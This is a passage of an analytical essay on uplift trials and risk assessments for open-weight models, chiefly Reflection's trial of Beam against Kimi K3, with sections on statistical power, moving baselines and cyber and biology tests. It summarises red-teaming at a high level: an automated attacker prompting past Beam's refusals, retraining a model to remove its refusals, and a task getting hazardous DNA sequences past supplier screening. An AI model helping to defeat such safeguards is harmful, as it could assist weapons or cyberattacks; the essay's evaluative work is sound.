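Paskov and colleagues grouped the difficulties their 16 interviewees described into nine kinds, several of which affected these trials. One is that a model can change during a study. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. One interviewee noticed that a model was refusing more requests after an update, but the old version was no longer available. Open-weight models make this easier to avoid because researchers can keep using the same copy.

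It is also difficult to keep the comparison group from using AI. Four of Active Site's 76 internet-only participants admitted using AI tools occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but such cheating makes a model look less useful than it is. It will probably get harder to prevent as companies build AI into search engines and other everyday software.

Participants also know whether they have a model, and those who expect it to help may try harder. This enthusiasm seems to have worn off in Active Site's trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

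Published trials may not be typical. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, because of commercial or security concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about trials that developers run but never mention.

### Would Meta have noticed effects this large?

The newer results provide realistic effect sizes for testing Meta's designs. An odds ratio of 4.16 converts to about 0.79 standard deviations by a standard method, and the difference in Active Site's cell-growing task is about 0.32 standard deviations. The table shows how often a planning trial would detect effects this large, depending on how many teams Meta had in each group.

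| True effect | 10 teams per group | 20 teams per group | 50 teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, as on the written biology tasks | 42% | 70% | 98% |
| 0.32, as in growing cells | 11% | 17% | 36% |

These figures are rough, because scoring an attack plan is different from checking for a correct answer or a living cell culture. But they show that a small planning trial could easily have missed even the large effect that Zhang and colleagues found, and that a trial with 200 people would usually have missed the smaller one. The hacking trial could also have missed a real effect. If Llama 3 had made novices complete phases at 1.4 times the normal rate, similar to Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task, Meta would still have found no significant difference about seven times in ten.

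### Does a null result from 2024 still count?

Active Site's participants used models much more capable than Llama 3.1 and had eight weeks to learn how to use them. If novices gained only modestly in the laboratory under those conditions, they would probably have gained little from Llama 3.1 in 2024. Active Site's result therefore supports Meta's judgement of low biological risk better than Meta's own trial does. However, the result applies only to novices, because Active Site excluded people with laboratory experience. It also does not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do.

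Amazon's trial gives some further support to Meta's null result, since a newer model produced no material uplift in biological or chemical planning. The strength of that support depends on how capable the unnamed model was.

Meta's result for Llama 3.1 is a poor guide to newer models. By mid-2025, access to the best models had a large effect on performance in written biology tasks, so a developer can no longer assume from a 2024 trial that a new model would add little to what novices can find online. Even for Llama 3.1, the result is less reliable now because people have more practice with AI and better software for running it.

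Zhang and colleagues' trial also gives a reason why an open release may look less risky compared with existing models. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, although most of the models were closed. An open model adds less if closed ones already answer the same questions. This argument applies only to questions that closed models answer, and it requires a comparison between models, which none of these trials made.

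## Reflection's trial of Beam against a rival open model

Reflection AI, an American developer, compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people wrote a hypothetical plan for producing a dangerous virus with help from Beam, and ten did so with Kimi K3. Nearly everyone scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial had no group working without a model.

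Reflection published Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, as Marshall reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). The technical report followed in November.

### Twenty people and five hours

An outside company recruited people who had not studied STEM subjects and had no education beyond undergraduate level. Twenty-one took part and one did not finish. Each had five hours and could use only the model they were given. Nobody did laboratory work.

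Reflection hid the models' names, so participants did not know which model they had. This made their expectations less likely to distort the result than in a trial with an internet-only group.

Nemesys Insights, the firm that had worked on Amazon's trial, drew up the marking scheme with two outside specialists. The scheme had 14 pass-or-fail indicators, weighted by importance, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order. One expert marked every plan. Reflection does not report whether it assigned the models at random, or whether the expert knew which model each participant had used.

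The scoring scheme left out several key indicators so that it would not be useful to an attacker. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that a plan with a perfect score might still not work, and a plan could score zero despite progress on one of the omitted steps.

### One participant made most of the difference

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
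| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |
| Mean without the highest scorer | 0 | about 1.1 |

The ten people in the Kimi K3 group scored 66 points in total, 56 of them from one person. The other nine averaged 1.1 points. Without the top scorer, the gap between the two groups' means shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.7.

Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant. Even if the two models were equally helpful and chance alone decided which scores ended up in which group, a gap of at least 6.2 points would appear 47% of the time, whenever the two highest scorers landed in the same group.

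Comparing how many people scored any points is no more informative, since two did with Kimi K3 and one did with Beam. If the true rates were 20% and 10%, a trial would need about 200 people per group to detect the difference reliably.

Reflection nevertheless describes the result as evidence of a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam. The data hardly support even that claim, because if the models were equally helpful, the person who scored 56 was just as likely to have been in the Beam group, which would have made Beam look more dangerous.

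### Can the trial show that neither model helps?

Reflection's main conclusion is that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". It presents this as the most that such a small study can support, but the claim is stronger than a finding of no clear difference between the models. Every participant had a model, so the trial had no comparison group without one against which to measure uplift.

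The conclusion has a reasonable defence. Scores could not go below zero, so the 17 people who scored zero with a model could not have scored lower without it. The models therefore did not measurably improve these 17 plans, whatever an internet-only group might have scored.

The defence does not cover the other three people. If the person who scored 56 would have scored zero with a search engine, Kimi K3 gave that person a lot of help. Reflection treats the score as an outlier, which is right for estimating the typical effect, but the danger comes from the few best plans, so this participant was the one most worth investigating. The person may have been unusually persistent, had prior knowledge, happened on a good line of questioning or been marked generously. RAND used its chat logs to work out why its best team had done well in 2024. Reflection could have done the same, but it reports no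 such analysis.

Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional successes with Beam. If one Beam user in ten could match the best Kimi K3 user, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten in the trial would do so. The trial can rule out only a success rate above about one in four.

The trial, like Active Site's laboratory study, also had a severe floor effect. The scores might have spread out with more time, marks for earlier and easier steps, or access to the internet, which a real attacker would have.

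Reflection's disclosure was much better than Meta's in 2024. Reflection published the sample size, every participant's score and a list of limitations, so outsiders can check its conclusion. It also describes the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### No retrained version

Refusals could explain some of the zeros. Reflection does not report how often either model refused in the trial, which used a version of Beam from shortly before the launch. On a SecureBio test of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam's users scored lower because it refused more often, retraining Beam to comply would remove the difference.

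The report's safety chapter describes no test of a version retrained in this way, by Reflection or by outside companies. The outside companies tried to get around Beam's refusals by prompting. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. It obtained harmful answers in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most of the scenarios in other areas, including cyberattacks. These results don't show how Beam would respond after retraining.

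This omission is hard to justify because Reflection recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning and worked with other companies to support that use. OpenAI had also published a method for testing fine-tuned models 15 months earlier, and the steps that helped most in biology were cheap.

Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker before running a test, including technical skill, knowledge, money and time. Reflection partly did this by choosing novices with five hours. A novice probably could not retrain a 501-billion-parameter model but could download a copy that somebody else had retrained, so the version with its refusals removed is relevant to this attacker too.

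### First place on a test of pathogen knowledge

Beam did much better at answering questions about biology than its users did at writing plans. Reflection compared it with 12 other open models on four SecureBio tests. (Most of these are newer versions than the ones OpenAI used for gpt-oss, so the scores are not directly comparable with that model's earlier results.)

| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Human experts | Beam's rank among 13 |
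|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities | 61.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% | 1st |
| Virology Capabilities, text only | 52.0% | 50.5% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33.0% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14.0% | 8th |

First place on the Human Pathogen test means little by itself, because the test has 100 questions and only one percentage point separated the top five models. Any of them could have come first with a slightly different set of questions. More importantly, Beam matched Kimi K3 on the two tests most closely related to dangerous pathogens, and scored about twice as high as the experts on both.

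This makes the trial's zeros harder to interpret. The participants had a model that knew a lot about the subject, and either they failed to get useful answers from it or the answers were not enough. The larger trials found that novices often get less from a model than it can give, which fits the first explanation, as do refusals. A second trial with a retrained Beam, or with people who had studied some biology, could help distinguish these explanations.

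Reflection also tested whether models could carry out DNA design tasks on a computer without human help. In one test, the model had to get hazardous sequences past the kind of screening that DNA suppliers use. Beam refused none of the tasks and averaged 27.9%, which put it eleventh. Kimi K3 came first with 46.2%. When only the best of three attempts at each task counted, Beam's score rose to 51.6%, which put it fifth. An attacker who could recognise a good attempt would care more about this second figure. However, there were only ten tasks, and nobody ordered or assembled any DNA.

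### Hacking tests with Irregular's challenges

For cyberattacks, Reflection tested Beam on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges instead of running a human trial. The challenges came from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Forty covered individual skills, and ten were long scenarios with several stages. Beam worked alone and could issue up to 1,000 commands in each challenge.

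Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It had the second-highest score on the 14 hard challenges, of which no model solved more than 6. It failed the single expert challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50 challenges. Beam beat every Western open model but not the leading open models overall.

Beam did well on the hard challenges but failed five easy ones, which is odd because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy set. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The software that connected Beam to its tools may have been at fault, because Reflection had not adapted it for security work. Beam may also have refused some challenges, as Reflection had trained it to decline some cyber requests, but the report gives no refusal figures for them. In either case, an attacker could get more out of the model than Reflection did.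 Reflection accepts that better software could raise the scores materially, but argues that they fall too steeply from medium to hard challenges for this to change its overall judgement.

Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across types of individual task, but it completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks and, "in its tested form", did not materially change the threat from cyberattacks. This is better evidence than Reflection's biology trial because an outside company reached the conclusion and the test did not depend on a few volunteers. The qualification about the tested form is important because anyone can alter the model.

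### How the baseline moved

Meta, OpenAI and Reflection each reported that a release added little risk, but they compared their models with different things.

| Developer | Comparison | What the comparison cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | People with only the internet | What Llama 3 added to other models |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o3 and existing open models, with a danger threshold based on the tools of 2021 | How much gpt-oss helped people |
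| Reflection, 2026 | People with Kimi K3 | How much either model helped people |

Reflection's risk ratings also use this moving baseline. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a rating defined in part as not materially expanding the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". For cyberattacks, the "Critical" rating requires a decisive contribution that would have been impossible with an open model already released or with a leading model that lacked robust safeguards. If another developer had already published a model that could shut down a power grid, a second model with the same ability would not be rated Critical and might even be rated Limited.

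Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels in this way without any single clear jump. They also expected that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

Small trials make the problem worse. In a hypothetical series of four releases, each model improves people's plans by half a standard deviation over the one before. Each developer tests its model against the previous one, with ten people per group. Each trial has about an 80% chance of showing no significant difference, so there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of the four shows one, even though the plans end up two standard deviations better than at the start. A trial of the same size comparing the fourth model with the original baseline would detect the change about 99% of the time.

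Reflection could have guarded against this by adding a third group with access only to the internet. Adding ten people would have increased the trial's size by half and provided some evidence about absolute risk. Reflection could also have compared later models with the same group, if it kept the task and marking the same.

### Where the baseline stood in 2026

Open models improved quickly during the year. In January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 achieved the best results then reported for searching and browsing the web on its own, according to Zhang. Browsing had helped raise gpt-oss's biology scores. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

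The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before that date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open model for cyberattacks in June, and with leading American closed models.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
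|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting known flaws in browser software | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running an attacker's own code, on any of the 41 browser flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models did so on an average of 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less helpful.

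Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. By comparison, in August 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 had completed even OpenAI's easy simulated networks without hints. The tests are different, but open models had clearly become much more capable within a year.

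Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. A developer that shows its model is no better at hacking than Kimi K3 has therefore shown much less about absolute risk than OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with o3. The two institutes tested only cyber abilities, so their results provide no outside check on Kimi K3 as a baseline for biology.

### Does withholding a similar model prevent anything?

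The obvious reply to Wallace and colleagues is that withholding one model achieves little when attackers can already download another just as good.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, makes a broader version of this argument in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He thinks open models will eventually cross every important capability threshold regardless of the law, and that heavy restrictions would have only "slightly delayed the inevitable". Restrictions might also lull people into thinking they no longer needed to prepare. He adds that if the United States restricted open models, attackers abroad would still have strong Chinese ones.

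FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, reports that Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, tenth among open-weight models. Most attackers looking for the most capable open model would therefore choose a different one. This is stronger evidence than the 20-person trial for Reflection's view that the release added little risk. However, a model's general rank can differ from its rank in dangerous fields, and Beam's results on pathogens and hard hacking challenges were better than tenth place would suggest.

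Beam is also easier to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as Beam. Stored at four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with about 250 gigabytes for Beam. An attacker who could not afford the hardware for Kimi K3 might be able to use or retrain Beam.

The reply does not justify a release that moves the frontier, because attackers then have no equal alternative. Lambert accepts this. He considers it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, and says that openly publishing a model far ahead of all others would carry serious risks. He estimates that Kimi K3 had cut the gap between open and closed models to perhaps three to five months. A delay of that length could give companies time to fix software flaws, though it would not prevent misuse permanently. It would help less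 against biological attacks, because defences such as vaccines and better DNA screening usually take longer to prepare.

A developer can therefore reasonably use a rival's open model to argue that its own release adds little. But somebody also has to judge whether the rival's model was safe to release, and Reflection did not do that in its comparison with Kimi K3.

### Other open models released in 2026

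Because outsiders can run open models, Reflection could publish safety results for its competitors' models as well as its own. Its comparison included Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests or steered the conversation towards something safe.

| Model | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
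|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 87.4% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| Beam | 83.3% | 86.2% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 85.1% | 81.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 67.1% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Inkling | 63.5% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% |

Reflection wrote this test and used it repeatedly while training Beam, which probably gave Beam an advantage. SecureBio's refusal test is a better check because it came from outside Reflection. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk biology requests on that test, ahead of Beam at 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b at 61.3%. Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3 each refused 35.9% or fewer.

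The models that refused less were not necessarily less capable. Inkling scored 55.5% on the virology test, ahead of Beam and Kimi K3, and Nemotron 3 Ultra was almost level with Beam on World-Class Biology. If a developer measures itself against "comparable open-weight models", its standard therefore depends partly on whichever competitor released the capable model with the weakest protections.

These figures also describe the models as their developers released them. Reflection's tables are useful for choosing a model to offer to the public, but they cannot show how the six would rank if someone removed their safeguards.

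The day before Beam's release, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open-weight model to date, according to Marshall. Reflection's comparison does not include this model.
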